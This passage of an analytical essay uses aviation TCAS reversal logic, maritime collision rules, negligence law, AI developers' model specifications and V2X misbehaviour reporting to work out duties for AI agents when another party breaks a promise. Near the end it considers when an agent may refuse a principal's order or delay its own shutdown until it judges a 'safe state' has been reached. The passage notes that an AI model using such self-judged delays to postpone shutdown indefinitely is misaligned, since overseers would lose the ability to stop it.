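Both aircraft over Überlingen carried TCAS version 7.0, which could reverse its advice during an encounter. Its designers had added this feature partly for cases in which one pilot disobeyed. European analysts had found in early 2000, before either accident, that the reversal could come too late or not at all. *SIR Final Report* (Chabert, 2004) describes two of the obstacles to reversal in detail.

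The first was a rule that TCAS could reverse a descent into a climb only if the aircraft was already at least 100 ft (30 m) above the other one, and a climb into a descent only if it was at least 100 ft below. If a disobedient crew and a compliant crew descended side by side at the same rate, neither condition was met, so the rule blocked a reversal when the aircraft most needed one.

The transponder addresses were the other obstacle to a reversal. Only the unit with the lower address could start one, and the other unit had to follow. The BFU lists the addresses, and the Tupolev's was lower, so only the computer in the aircraft whose pilot had disobeyed could start a reversal.

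Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar explain in *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic* (2006) that version 7.0 kept its advice as long as that advice was projected to work, and that the projection assumed the aircraft's own pilots would follow it. The Tupolev's unit would therefore have been projecting a climb while the aircraft descended.

A reversal could also come too late to help. In an incident over Belgium in July 2001, one pilot descended against advice to climb while the other crew descended as advised. When Chabert's team replayed the radar data through version 7.0, the reversal came one second before the closest approach. The aircraft passed 108 ft apart vertically.

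### What version 7.1 does instead

In version 7.1, each unit compares its own aircraft's vertical speed with the advice it has issued. If the pilots aren't complying, it projects the aircraft's actual movement instead of the movement it advised. This check alone can't start a reversal when the disobedient aircraft has the higher address, so the compliant aircraft's unit also predicts the vertical distance between the two when they meet. If the predicted distance stays dangerously small over several checks, that unit can reverse the advice itself. The designers also relaxed the 100 ft rule.

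After a reversal, the compliant crew hears a new instruction, such as "climb, climb NOW", and the disobedient crew receives advice that matches what it is already doing. TCAS bases the new advice on the disobedient crew's actual behaviour instead of trying to correct it, and directs the compliant crew to change because that crew is the one likely to respond.

*TCAS RA not Followed* (2017), a study by the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, gives two limits on when a reversal can happen. At least 10 seconds must have passed since the first advice, to give slow pilots a chance to comply, and at least 4 seconds must remain before the closest approach. Over Überlingen, a reversal would have been possible between 21:35:06 and 21:35:28.

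How much it would have helped depends on the moment. Suppose the Boeing's pilots had reacted to the reversal within 2.5 seconds, changed direction at the 0.35 g that designers expect and climbed at 1,500 ft per minute, while the Tupolev continued as it did:

| Boeing receives "climb, climb NOW" | Time left | Approximate vertical separation |
|---|---|---|
| 21:35:10 | 22 s | 1,300 ft |
| 21:35:20 | 12 s | 500 ft |
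| 21:35:28 | 4 s | 13 ft |

With 4 seconds left, the pilots would have needed more than half that time to react. These figures are estimates from the recorded speeds. They do not show when version 7.1 would have reversed its advice, although Chabert concludes that the new logic could have made a reversal possible.

Some disobedience was accidental. The most common advice in version 7.0 was "adjust vertical speed, adjust", which always meant slowing the climb or descent, but many pilots did the opposite. Version 7.1 replaced that advice with "level off, level off".

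### What the simulations found

Zeitlin and colleagues bring together several independent tests of the new reversal logic, including some by the research organisation MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The researchers simulated the same encounters with and without TCAS and counted near-collisions, in which aircraft passed within 100 ft vertically and 500 ft horizontally. They divided the number with TCAS by the number without it, so a result of 10% means TCAS leaves a tenth of the original risk.

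| Simulated airspace | Encounters per run | Both crews comply | One ignores TCAS, old logic | One ignores TCAS, new logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (MITRE) | 1,086,000 | 2.3% | 9.7% | 8.1% |
| Europe (Lincoln Laboratory) | 1,000,000 | 2.0% | 23.1% | 20.2% |
| International standard test (Lincoln Laboratory) | 1,140,000 | 1.0% | 42.2% | 32.0% |

TCAS still removes most of the risk when only one crew complies, so a crew gains a lot by following it even if the other may not. In the European simulation, the new logic cuts the remaining risk by about an eighth, whereas having both crews comply cuts it by about nine-tenths.

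The improvement looks small partly because most simulated pilots who ignored TCAS didn't fly into the other aircraft's escape path. Lincoln Laboratory also ran 250,000 encounters designed to resemble the two accidents, in which the new logic prevented 46% of near-collisions. It prevented only 24% at the lowest altitudes, where TCAS gives its advice just 15 to 20 seconds ahead and has little time to detect disobedience.

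Slow compliance was also a serious problem. TCAS sometimes causes a near-collision that would not have happened without it. Lincoln Laboratory found such cases about 40 times as often when one crew ignored TCAS's advice, and about 100 times as often when both crews complied slowly, as when both complied promptly. The new logic did little to help when pilots responded slowly.

A later stress test measured what the change costs crews who do everything right. Chludzinski (2009), in *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1*, analysed about 8.4 million encounters, many timed to be as hard as possible for TCAS:

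| Situation | Near-collisions prevented by version 7.1 | New near-collisions |
|---|---|---|
| One crew ignores its advice | 648 | 40 |
| Only one aircraft has TCAS | 223 | 18 |
| Both crews comply | 0 | 23 |

The 23 new near-collisions mostly involved one aircraft climbing or descending at 5,000 ft per minute when TCAS instructed it to change direction. The aircraft took so long to respond that it seemed to be disobeying, so TCAS needlessly reversed its instructions. Nearly all of these cases also involved an unusual combination of equipment. The counts don't represent real frequencies, but they show that protection against defectors can harm cooperators when the system misclassifies a slow response as a refusal.

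Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how many pilots disobey. Zeitlin and colleagues put the break-even point at about 99% compliance. Above that level, the old logic is slightly safer. When compliance is substantially lower, keeping the old logic is about seven times as risky as upgrading.

They also estimated that the flaw would cause one mid-air collision in Europe every four years, with an uncertainty range from about one a year to one every 30 years. This estimate is based on only two incidents at one airline.

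### How often pilots disobey

Actual compliance is well below 99% on most measures. EUROCONTROL's 2017 study collected estimates that range from 1% to 35% of advisories not followed, largely because the sources count different things:

| Source | Share not followed |
|---|---|
| Keyword search of airline reports, Europe | 1% |
| Keyword search of airline reports, worldwide | 4% |
| EUROCONTROL's pilot survey | about 11% |
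| Data from 2011, aircraft in cruising airspace | 35% |

The 35% consists of 21% who flew at the wrong vertical speed, 11% who didn't react and 3% who moved the opposite way. The 3% is the most relevant to the two accidents. If the survey's 11% rate of not reacting applies to each crew independently, at least one of two crews doesn't react in about 21% of encounters.

The survey had 3,800 responses from 90 countries. It was voluntary and relied on memory, so pilots may have left out mistakes they never noticed. It is more useful for explaining why pilots disobey on purpose. In more than 70% of the cases where pilots ignored an advisory without a valid reason, the pilot could see what appeared to be the other aircraft.

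These pilots were probably trying to be safe, but the aircraft a pilot sees may not be the one that triggered the advice. Even when it is, the pilot may misjudge its path, especially at night. The pilot also can't see what TCAS has advised the other crew to do.

Disobedience is rare as a share of all flying because advisories are rare. One European airline recorded about one per 6,500 flight hours. But EUROCONTROL examined 90 serious losses of separation in European cruising airspace, and in two of the seven most severe, a crew didn't follow TCAS and only luck prevented a collision.

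### Whose instruction comes first

In 2002, a pilot who received conflicting instructions from TCAS and a controller could find official support for following either one. European guidance favoured TCAS. The Tupolev's operating manual described visual lookout and controllers' instructions as the main protection, with TCAS as an extra. International rules left the decision to the pilot's best judgement. The BFU lists these incomplete and partly contradictory rules among the causes of the collision.

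Japanese and German investigators both called for TCAS to take precedence. According to FindZebra's *2001 Japan Airlines Mid-Air Incident*, the International Civil Aviation Organization changed its rules to match in November 2003. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012) tells pilots to follow TCAS advice even when it contradicts a controller.

The main exception to following TCAS advice is when doing so would endanger the aircraft. An earlier exception, in American guidance from 2001, let pilots disregard TCAS if they had definitely seen the other aircraft and could keep clear of it. EUROCONTROL's 2017 study urges pilots to comply even when they can see the traffic.

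German rules in force at the time of the collision also prohibited a pilot who decided not to follow the advice from manoeuvring in the opposite direction. This is a useful model for limiting overrides, because it preserves a principal's right to refuse but rules out the one response that defeats the other party's escape. In the earlier arithmetic, a pilot who only ignores the advice leaves 700 ft of separation, while one who manoeuvres against it leaves none.

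Ladkin objects to making obedience to TCAS compulsory. A controller may be steering a pilot away from a third aircraft that TCAS can't detect, for example because it has no working transponder. Over Überlingen, the controller wrongly told the Tupolev's crew about traffic to the right, when the Boeing was to the left. A rational crew could have concluded that a third aircraft was nearby and that climbing was dangerous.

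This is incomplete as an account of the accident, because the crew had started descending before they heard about traffic to the right. But the dilemma is real, and a fixed order of precedence handles it badly. TCAS gets precedence because it coordinates both aircraft, which the controller usually can't do in time, but TCAS can still be wrong.

The rule also works better if controllers know when TCAS has given a crew advice. They are supposed to stop issuing contrary instructions once they know, but they depend on a busy crew to tell them. Both Ladkin and the Japanese investigators suggest sending the advice to controllers automatically. An AI agent that has made a commitment could likewise show it to anyone who can give the agent orders, so that nobody breaks the commitment by accident.

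Another approach is to let the autopilot fly the advised manoeuvre. The 2017 study identified this as the only measure available in the cockpit that could reduce the effects of pilots not following TCAS correctly. Using the autopilot makes compliance the default, and the crew can still intervene.

### Planning for pilots who may not comply

TCAS's intended successor, ACAS X, takes disobedience into account earlier. Engineers wrote the TCAS rules by hand, whereas ACAS X looks up its advice in a table that a computer calculated in advance by weighing the likely results of each option. In 2011, James Chryssanthacopoulos and Mykel Kochenderfer, who worked on this method at Lincoln Laboratory, extended it to include uncertainty in how pilots respond, so the calculation can favour advice that still works if the pilot reacts late or not at all.

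Until it detects a problem, Version 7.1 assumes that pilots will obey, whereas this method allows for disobedience from the first advisory. Reversals are still necessary, because the compliant aircraft has to change direction in time if the other crew flies the wrong way.

### How far the comparison carries

TCAS has several advantages that most AI agents will lack. It usually deals with two aircraft at a time and moves them only vertically, so "the opposite direction" is always clear. Researchers have proved its method correct for two aircraft, but Ladkin noted in 2004 that nobody had done so for every case with three. When many agents share a space, a reversal that avoids one of them may cause a collision with another. A car halfway across a lane marking has fewer ways to escape than an aircraft, since it may have traffic behind it as well as beside it.

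Aircraft also have more time than cars. TCAS gives its advice about 35 seconds ahead at high altitude and waits at least 10 seconds before reversing it, while the owner in the merging example closes the promised gap in about four seconds. An automated car doesn't have to wait for a human pilot to react, so it could check compliance within a fraction of a second, but it would need much stricter limits on how long it assumes the other car is complying.

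Regulators needed many years to correct the flaw, even though they can require the same equipment on every airliner. Analysts identified it in early 2000, and the European deadline for upgrading existing aircraft was 1 December 2015. Fleets could upgrade gradually because the old and new versions worked together. In MITRE's and Lincoln Laboratory's simulations, one old unit paired with one new unit did slightly better than two old units. An ecosystem of agents from competing developers might take even longer to agree on a repair.

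The principals are different too. Pilots are trained to respond to TCAS, yet by the survey's estimate they still don't follow about one advisory in nine. Car owners and office workers would have had no such training. Pilots also rarely gain anything by disobeying, and a collision would kill them as well. In both accidents, the crew that disobeyed was trying to avoid a crash but trusted the wrong source.

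That shared interest makes it safe for version 7.1 to accommodate a defector. No pilot would fly against the advice just to make another aircraft move, but a car owner might override their car to make another car move, just as drivers and pedestrians can exploit a car that always yields. A road version of the reversal would therefore need a separate penalty for defectors, such as not letting them into gaps later.

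## What existing rules require of the party that complies

Sailors, drivers and judges had to decide what a careful party owes a careless one long before AI agents existed. Many of their rules came from real collisions and the lawsuits that followed, so they are good evidence of which duties people can accept. The rules that AI developers write for their models are only a few years old and have no such history.

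### At sea: hold course, then act

When two power-driven vessels are crossing and might collide, the one with the other on its right-hand side is the "give-way vessel" and must keep clear. The other is the "stand-on vessel" and must keep its course and speed. Briggs and Hamblen, two judges of the UK Supreme Court, set out this division of duties in a 2021 judgment.

Rule 17 of the international collision regulations covers what the stand-on vessel does if the other fails to give way. Its duties change as the danger grows:

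1. It must hold its course and speed.
2. It may manoeuvre as soon as it becomes apparent that the other vessel isn't taking appropriate action.
3. It must manoeuvre once the other vessel can no longer prevent the collision alone.

A stand-on vessel has a duty to hold its course. Practical Boat Owner's *Stand-on vessel* explains that a steady course makes the vessel easy to avoid, and that a collision could result if both vessels changed course. It adds that the regulations give no vessel a right of way over others.

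Before the 1972 regulations there was no second stage, so a stand-on vessel had to hold its course almost to the last moment. Permission to act earlier creates a new risk that both vessels may act at the same time and cancel out each other's manoeuvres. Under Rule 17, a power-driven stand-on vessel that acts early must therefore not turn left for a vessel on its left, if circumstances allow. The give-way vessel will usually turn right to pass behind, so a left turn by the stand-on vessel would bring the two together. The German aviation rule against manoeuvring opposite to TCAS advice has the same purpose.

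Two further details suit agents that can't see one another's motives. FindLaw's *Action by stand-on vessel* reproduces the version of the rule for American inland waters, which requires the stand-on vessel to act when the vessels have come too close "from any cause". The give-way vessel must still keep clear. The stand-on vessel can therefore act to avoid a collision without first working out who is to blame, and without taking on the blame itself.

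Ships have far more time than cars. Two ships crossing at right angles at 15 knots are eight and a half minutes from colliding when they are three nautical miles apart. In the merging example, the owner needs about four seconds to close the gap. The gap keeps growing for the first second and is back to its promised size after two, so a merging car that monitored only the gap would lose half the available time. The second stage therefore has to begin when the car's sensors detect the acceleration.

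Having priority doesn't protect a careless vessel from blame. The case before Briggs and Hamblen arose from a 2015 collision between the container ship *Ever Smart* and the tanker *Alexandra 1*, near the port of Jebel Ali. The Supreme Court held that the crossing rules applied, so *Alexandra 1* had to give way to *Ever Smart*. When the case returned to the Admiralty court, the judge still put 70% of the liability on *Ever Smart*, which had been on the wrong side of the channel and had kept a poor lookout.

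### On the road: priority that others must give

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, the source of the safe-distance rule used earlier, also includes the rule that "right of way is given, not taken". A car with a green light may not drive into someone who has run a red light. Another rule requires a car to avoid an accident whenever it can do so without causing another.

The model, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, defines a correct response to each kind of dangerous situation. If every car responds correctly, no car hits another. If only one does, the model guarantees that this car will never cause a collision, but it may still be in one. The merging car could therefore follow the model perfectly and still end up against the crash barrier.

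UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that steer and brake for themselves on motorways, turns the duty to avoid accidents into a number. Suppose a slower car cuts in ahead. Provided its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the automated car must avoid hitting it if the time to collision is more than

v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The first term is the time to collision that a car needs if it brakes at 6 m/s², and the 0.35 seconds allows for a delay.

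| Speed difference | Time to collision | Gap when the other car cuts in |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 0.77 s | 3.8 m |
| 10 m/s | 1.18 s | 11.8 m |
| 20 m/s | 2.02 s | 40 m |

The formula depends only on whether a car with good brakes and prompt sensors could have avoided a collision, not on whether the other driver was entitled to cut in. This is a sensible form for a duty to avoid harm, since engineers can test compliance and manufacturers know where the duty ends.

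The regulation also allows a driver to override the system by steering, braking or accelerating, but the system may reduce or suppress that input if it detects that the input is creating an imminent risk of collision. This would permit an automated car to resist its owner for a few seconds in the merging example. The regulation does not require such resistance, so a manufacturer that always lets the driver override the system also complies.

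### Who pays afterwards

Courts usually divide the cost of an accident according to fault. Under comparative negligence, an injured party recovers its loss minus its own share of the blame. American states differ over what happens when that share is large, and a few still use the older rule of contributory negligence, under which any fault at all usually bars recovery. Here is what a compliant party with a loss of $40,000 could recover from the defector:

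| Rule | Compliant party 20% at fault | Compliant party 55% at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Pure comparative negligence (California, New York) | $32,000 | $18,000 |
| Modified comparative negligence (most states) | $32,000 | Nothing |
| Contributory negligence (Maryland, Virginia) | Nothing | Nothing |

A compliant agent that sees another party break a promise and carries on anyway can therefore cost its principal a lot of money. Where contributory negligence applies, courts soften it with the doctrine of last clear chance, which lets a careless victim recover damages if the other side had the last chance to prevent the accident. The doctrine supports the logic of Rule 17's third stage, in which the duty to act falls on whoever can still act, regardless of how the danger arose.

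Courts also make allowances for haste. Someone who faces a sudden emergency they didn't create only has to act as a reasonable person would in that emergency, even if a better choice is obvious later. How much allowance software deserves is less clear. An automated car doesn't panic, and it may have had 0.35 seconds to react when a person would have needed more than one second, so a court could reasonably expect more of it.

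### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI publishes its intended rules for its models in the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version on 29 October 2026 and organises it around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, while the value of care covers the circumstances of the people affected and relevant social norms. The people affected by a broken promise include a driver in the next lane.

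When instructions conflict, however, the outcome depends mainly on who gave them. In the previous version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) set out a chain of command that put fixed "root" rules first, followed by OpenAI's system-level rules, then instructions from the developer who builds an application, then those from the user. Within a level, a later instruction replaced an earlier one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared that version with the updated one and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

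Applied to an agent that has promised something under a shared protocol, the ranking gives these results, unless the breach is harmful enough to fall under a root rule:

| Who told the agent to keep its promises | The user orders a breach | The developer orders a breach |
|---|---|---|
| The user | The agent breaks the promise | The agent breaks the promise |
| The developer | The agent keeps it | The agent breaks the promise |
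| OpenAI, at system level | The agent keeps it | The agent keeps it |

A protocol rule therefore constrains a principal only if someone above that principal wrote it. A haulage firm that builds its own fleet software is the developer, so its agents are bound by an ordinary promise to someone else's lorry only for as long as the firm wishes. The other lorry's agent can't change this by objecting, because the 2025 version gives tool outputs and quoted text no authority unless a higher instruction delegates it. A message from another agent is therefore information to weigh, not an order.

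Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 version adds several rules that bear on overrides. A model should warn people about consequences they may have overlooked but leave the decision to them. It must support oversight, correction and shutdown, and it may not get round a prohibition by delegating the forbidden act or doing it indirectly. The principle that a model should control and communicate its side effects used to be a root rule, but a user can now explicitly switch it off. For the owner on the motorway, the danger to the merging car is such a side effect. Mowshowitz regrets this change, although when he consulted Claude Opus, its answer was that the change made no practical difference.

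The Spec describes behaviour OpenAI is aiming for. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" it. OpenAI measured overall compliance at 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those models are older than today's, and the tests covered everything, including tone, so the figures don't show how often a model would protect a third party from its user.

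Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, offers outsiders more protection. It distinguishes principals, whose instructions Claude follows, from everyone else. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. The constitution's standards for a good professional include doing what you say you will do and not harming or deceiving third parties on a principal's behalf. Claude should be courteous to other agents if they are courteous too, and may become suspicious of those that act with ill intent.

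Claude's constitution comes close to a code for agents in a mixed ecosystem. Under it, Claude should keep its word and should also respect a principal's final decision after raising concerns. These standards conflict when a principal orders Claude to break a harmless promise, and the constitution leaves the choice between them to judgement.

### Where the law protects an override, and where it stops

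Some laws require that people be able to override a machine. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. Makers of these systems must design them so that a human overseer can disregard, override or reverse their output, and can halt them "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for these requirements, but EU lawmakers have since moved to postpone it to December 2027 or later.

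Article 14 applies to fewer agents than its wording suggests. Cars come under separate vehicle rules, and an ordinary coding agent isn't high-risk. A roadside computer that coordinates a junction might be, since the Act's list includes safety components in the management of road traffic. For such a system, the phrase "safe state" is important because cutting the power while one car is waiting and another is crossing on the computer's instructions would stop the computer without making anyone safe. A designer could satisfy the article and protect compliant agents by having the stop button cancel future manoeuvres but let the current one finish.

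Other people's property also limits a principal's right to direct an agent. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a browser whose agent can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon objected that it had not authorised the agent and that Comet presented the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity replied that an agent working for a user has the same permissions as the user. In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary order, after finding strong evidence that Comet entered accounts with the customer's permission but without Amazon's. Later that month an appeals court put the order on hold pending Perplexity's appeal. Neither decision settles the dispute. The judge's distinction resembles Wei and colleagues' rule about promises, because under both a principal can give only its own permission.

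Banks are also choosing to let agents read data but not act on accounts. *The Insider Problem* (Brown, 2026) cites a CNBC report that JPMorgan won't let outside agents act in customers' accounts, although they can read some data, such as a balance, through an approved connector. The bank says this is for safety, but it is also testing its own agent, which moves customers' money. Amazon similarly has shopping tools to protect. An agent that obeys every site's rules may therefore be serving the site owner's commercial interests as well as safety. Agents have more reason to obey a shared protocol than one powerful member's terms, particularly if all the principals had a say in the protocol.

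### Avoiding harm without paying for everything

These rules suggest six duties for a compliant agent. The best supported is to avoid harm even when somebody else is at fault. Rule 17, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and UN Regulation 157 all contain this duty, and under comparative negligence, an injured party that fails to take reasonable care to avoid harm can recover less in damages.

Small losses to the agent's own principal, such as a few seconds of delay, an abandoned lane change or a lost hour of computing, are easy to justify. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety sets a limit by requiring that avoiding one accident not cause another. The merging car doesn't have to swerve into a wall to spare the owner who closed the gap, and it must not swerve into a motorcyclist to spare its own passengers.

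The duty also has to end when the emergency does. In the shared fishery, three agents can protect the stock by taking less after a fourth starts overfishing. Taking less for one round while they organise a response is like braking for someone who has run a red light, but none of these rules requires a careful party to keep subsidising the defector in every round. Once the immediate danger is over, the agent can move to a fallback mode that leaves it less exposed, even if that inconveniences the defector.

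### Not retaliating

The law supports the earlier conclusion that an agent should retaliate only by refusing favours. It generally treats force used to stop an attack very differently from force used in retaliation. Closing a gap on a car because it closed one yesterday is retaliation, since there is no longer an attack to stop.

The objection is that the principal loses a deterrent, which matters most where the same agents meet repeatedly. But the agent can still protect itself, because Anthropic's constitution permits suspicion towards a hostile agent, and that is enough to justify asking for proof or declining a risky joint manoeuvre.

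### Signalling truthfully and refusing to help

At sea, a crew that doubts whether another vessel is doing enough to avoid a collision must sound at least five short, rapid blasts on the whistle. It can do this without knowing what the other crew intends. A merging car could send an equivalent message, such as "the gap is closing, I am returning to my lane", so that the cars behind can predict its movement.

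Truthful signalling is a small burden for a compliant agent's principal but a larger one for the defector's, because the overridden agent would have to stop broadcasting "under way" when its owner may want the broadcast to continue. The owner can fairly keep the reason for the change private, such as a missed flight, but other drivers need to know that the promise no longer holds. A false signal does more damage than silence, since a car that receives no signal at least relies on its sensors.

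Agents should also refuse to help with the breach. If one lorry's agent breaks a promise, the other lorries in its fleet should not block the next lane for it, and the Model Spec's ban on indirect action bars an agent from handing a forbidden job to a less scrupulous one. The principal may lose an advantage that it had no right to. However, getting out of a defector's way also helps the defector. When TCAS reverses its advice, the compliant crew makes room for the crew that disobeyed. A workable test is whether the act would still be needed if the agent cared only about safety, which allows making room but not blocking a lane.

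An agent may also help break an agreement without knowing it. A coding agent that merges a colleague's change can't always tell whether the change breaks an agreement with a third team. The duty should therefore cover only breaches that the agent knows about or could have found with an ordinary check.

### Reporting and returning

Unlimited reporting is harder to justify. A report helps others avoid the danger and allows compensation later, but it may reveal the principal's own business, and a mistaken report can ruin an innocent party's reputation. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should basically rule out reporting human misconduct to outsiders without authorisation, because the company doesn't yet trust Claude's judgement enough. Few principals would use an agent that informed on people whenever it suspected a breach.

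Both problems shrink if the principals agree in advance on what their agents report and to whom. The reports should describe conduct, not motive. A sensor can support "It accelerated at 2 m/s² while I was crossing the marking" but not "Its owner jumped the queue", which would be false if a lorry had been about to hit the owner's car from behind. UN Regulation 157 similarly requires the car to record when a driver overrides the system and by which control.

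Existing law offers the least support for returning to cooperation, though there are precedents for letting a breach expire. The collision regulations require a vessel to check that its avoiding action is working until the other vessel is "finally past and clear", after which the ordinary rules apply again. Penalty points on a British driver's licence generally stop counting towards a ban after three years. An agent can adapt both limits by resuming normal traffic with a defector as soon as the danger has passed, but waiting longer before accepting another promise that its safety would depend on. Accepting such a promise exposes its principal to a second betrayal, so the wait should grow with the harm a betrayal could do. A coding agent might accept a new promise within the hour if it can reverse any bad change.

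### Should the overridden agent obey, refuse or warn?

So far the duties have mostly fallen on the agents around the defector. The overridden agent is in a worse position, because its own principal wants the breach. OpenAI broadly wants its models to warn the principal and then obey, within fixed limits. Anthropic allows Claude to refuse as a conscientious objector, but not to resist legitimate oversight or shutdown. Together with the traffic rules, these policies suggest that an agent should treat an order to stop differently from an order to do something.

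| The principal's order | Nobody yet relies on the promise | Somebody would be in danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop, or hand over control | Obey | Obey, after reaching a safe state |
| Break the promise | Warn, then obey and announce it | Refuse, or wait until the other party is clear |
| Send a false signal | Refuse | Refuse |

In the merging example, if the owner says "don't let that one in" before the other car has begun to move over, the agent obeys and sends the other car a cancellation. If the other car is halfway across, the agent holds the gap for a few more seconds and explains why.

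An agent that decides for itself when it has reached a safe state to stop in could put off its own shutdown indefinitely, which is what theorists of corrigibility fear. The delay therefore needs a fixed maximum that the agent can't extend. For road vehicles, the merging protocol's eight-second timer would be a reasonable model.

Refusing also goes wrong when the principal knows more than the agent does. For example, a car's owner may have seen a lorry in the mirror. One practical answer is to base how much an agent may resist on how the principal overrides it. An agent can question a spoken order, but when a driver puts a foot on the pedal, there is no time to argue, and the driver has taken over part of the responsibility. Regulation 157's exception would still let the car reduce the effect of the driver's input if it detects an imminent crash, though this would also weaken some justified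 overrides, as shared control does in a platoon. Where the principal has time to read a warning, giving one takes little effort. A coding agent may only need to say "another team is relying on this interface until Friday", because the principal may never have known about the promise.

### Do these duties reward the defector?

An obvious objection is that these requirements favor selfish principals. The owner who closes the gap arrives sooner, while the merging car brakes, doesn't retaliate, gives accurate information and waits for another opening. Pedestrians already have reason to step out in front of a car that always stops. If compliant agents reliably bear the consequences of every breach, principals will learn to commit more of them.

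The usual reply is that the compliant agent should do whatever keeps people safe during the emergency, and somebody with more time and better evidence should decide later who pays and whether to punish anyone. Drivers have long followed this arrangement, braking for someone who runs a red light and then claiming any damages from that person's insurer.

The separation also allows a fair result when an override was justified. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation*, a Minnesota case from 1910, a crew kept their ship tied to a dock during a violent storm, and the waves threw it repeatedly against the dock. The court accepted that the crew had acted prudently but still made the shipowner pay $500 for the damage. An owner who closes a gap to escape a runaway lorry could likewise owe compensation for any damage but deserve no penalty.

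Whether the reply works depends on how often anyone catches the defector. A penalty removes the gain from a breach only if

p × F ≥ G

where G is the gain, F the penalty and p the chance of having to pay it. If closing a gap is worth $1 to an owner and the others can identify one offender in twenty, the penalty has to be at least $20. If they can identify nobody, no penalty is large enough.

Legal enforcement is weakest for small losses. No one will sue over five lost seconds, and insurers only hear about crashes, so the courts leave most broken promises unpunished even where the law is clear. A driver who loses five seconds to each of a thousand queue-jumpers has lost well over an hour but has no claim worth bringing against any of them. Compensation for breaches of that size would have to come from the protocol itself, perhaps as priority in a later queue. Some losses are also beyond repair.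 Damages won't restore a collapsed fishery, so a group that shares a resource like that has good reason to restrict a defector's access before working out what the defector owes.

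## Safeguards built into the shared system

Courts won't hear a case over five lost seconds, so the shared system has to deal with most broken promises itself. It can't rely on the agents' judgement, because an overridden agent does what its principal wants. Engineers have faced similar problems with vehicle radio, the internet and electricity grids, and some of their safeguards have been in use for decades.

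### What a signed message proves

*A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) describes a design for American cars that broadcast their position and speed up to ten times a second. Each car signs every message and attaches a certificate, which an authority issues only to approved devices. Receivers check the signature before acting on the message.

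If a car had a single permanent certificate, anyone with a few roadside receivers could follow it. Each car therefore carries many certificates that work as pseudonyms, and it might switch to a new one every five minutes. At full scale the system would issue about 300 billion certificates a year for 300 million vehicles. Several organisations share the work of issuing them, and at least two would have to collude to track a car.

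The signature shows that an approved device sent the message unaltered, but not that the message is true or that the software is still driving.

Other cars can supply some of the missing evidence. ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2* (2026), a European standard, defines how a car reports suspicious messages to a central misbehaviour authority. The report includes the messages themselves, so the authority can check who signed them without trusting the reporter.

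Suppose the yielding car in the merging example keeps broadcasting "under way" while its routine messages show it speeding up. The merging car could report both messages, and the yielding car could hardly deny having sent them. The standard has specific formats for routine status messages and hazard warnings, so engineers would probably have to add a check for broken manoeuvre promises.

ETSI defines misbehaviour as sending false, misleading or unauthorised information, which doesn't include dangerous driving. If an owner makes the yielding car accelerate and close the gap, and the car accurately broadcasts that it is accelerating, it stays within the rules of the radio network and there may be nothing to report.

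### Excluding a car takes days

In Brecht and colleagues' design, the authority excludes a car like this:

1. It collects reports from many cars and looks for patterns.
2. It asks a separate organisation whether two suspicious certificates belong to the same device. The answer can be a plain yes or no, which doesn't identify the owner.
3. If it confirms the misbehaviour, it has the device blocked from getting new certificates.
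4. It publishes a revocation list. Each entry lets other cars work out the device's current and future certificates but not its past ones, so the owner's earlier journeys stay private.
5. Cars that have received the list ignore the device's messages.

5GAA's *Misbehaviour Detection for V2X* (2024), a white paper from an association of car and telecoms companies, mentions that a full cycle of detection and response can take a week. The owner in the merging example closes the gap in four seconds, so the response can take about 150,000 times as long as the offence.

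The list then has to reach the other cars. Commuters drive for an average of 46 minutes a day, and *Scalable & Resilient Vehicle-Centric Certificate Revocation List Distribution in Vehicular Communication Systems* (2020) notes that distributing a full list can take longer than a trip. The European system doesn't require such lists, according to *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022). It only refuses to issue new certificates to blocked vehicles, which can keep using their existing certificates until those expire.

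Revocation therefore can't protect the merging car, only people who encounter the owner later. A single offence may not lead to revocation at all. 5GAA suggests that doing nothing may be right when misbehaviour is mild, or when it ends long before the authority could respond. Under its illustrative ratings, forcing one car into an emergency manoeuvre without injury would count as "low" severity if the victim needed sensors to detect the breach. Repeated misbehaviour and danger to road users are grounds for suspension, but 5GAA says deployed systems haven't yet specified when each penalty applies and warns that the results may seem unfair.

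Online agents are easier to exclude once somebody has decided to do it, because a repository's server can check an agent's status at every request and refuse the next one. Reaching that decision is slower because somebody must first establish what happened.

### Announcing that a human has taken over

A much faster safeguard is for the car itself to announce the override, which takes about a tenth of a second. The car could report both that a human is now driving and that an earlier promise no longer holds.

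Broadcasting a "human driving" flag reduces privacy. If 50 cars are within radio range and humans have overridden 2% of them, on average only one car shows the flag. An eavesdropper can then keep following that car after it changes its pseudonymous certificate, which the change is meant to prevent. Over time, an insurer or employer could also use the flags to learn how often someone takes the wheel.

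Owners would also have a reason to hide the flag if other cars stopped opening gaps for anyone who showed it. If that lost cooperation delays an owner by 30 seconds and the system catches one concealment in twenty, the earlier penalty rule requires a penalty equivalent to at least ten minutes of delay.

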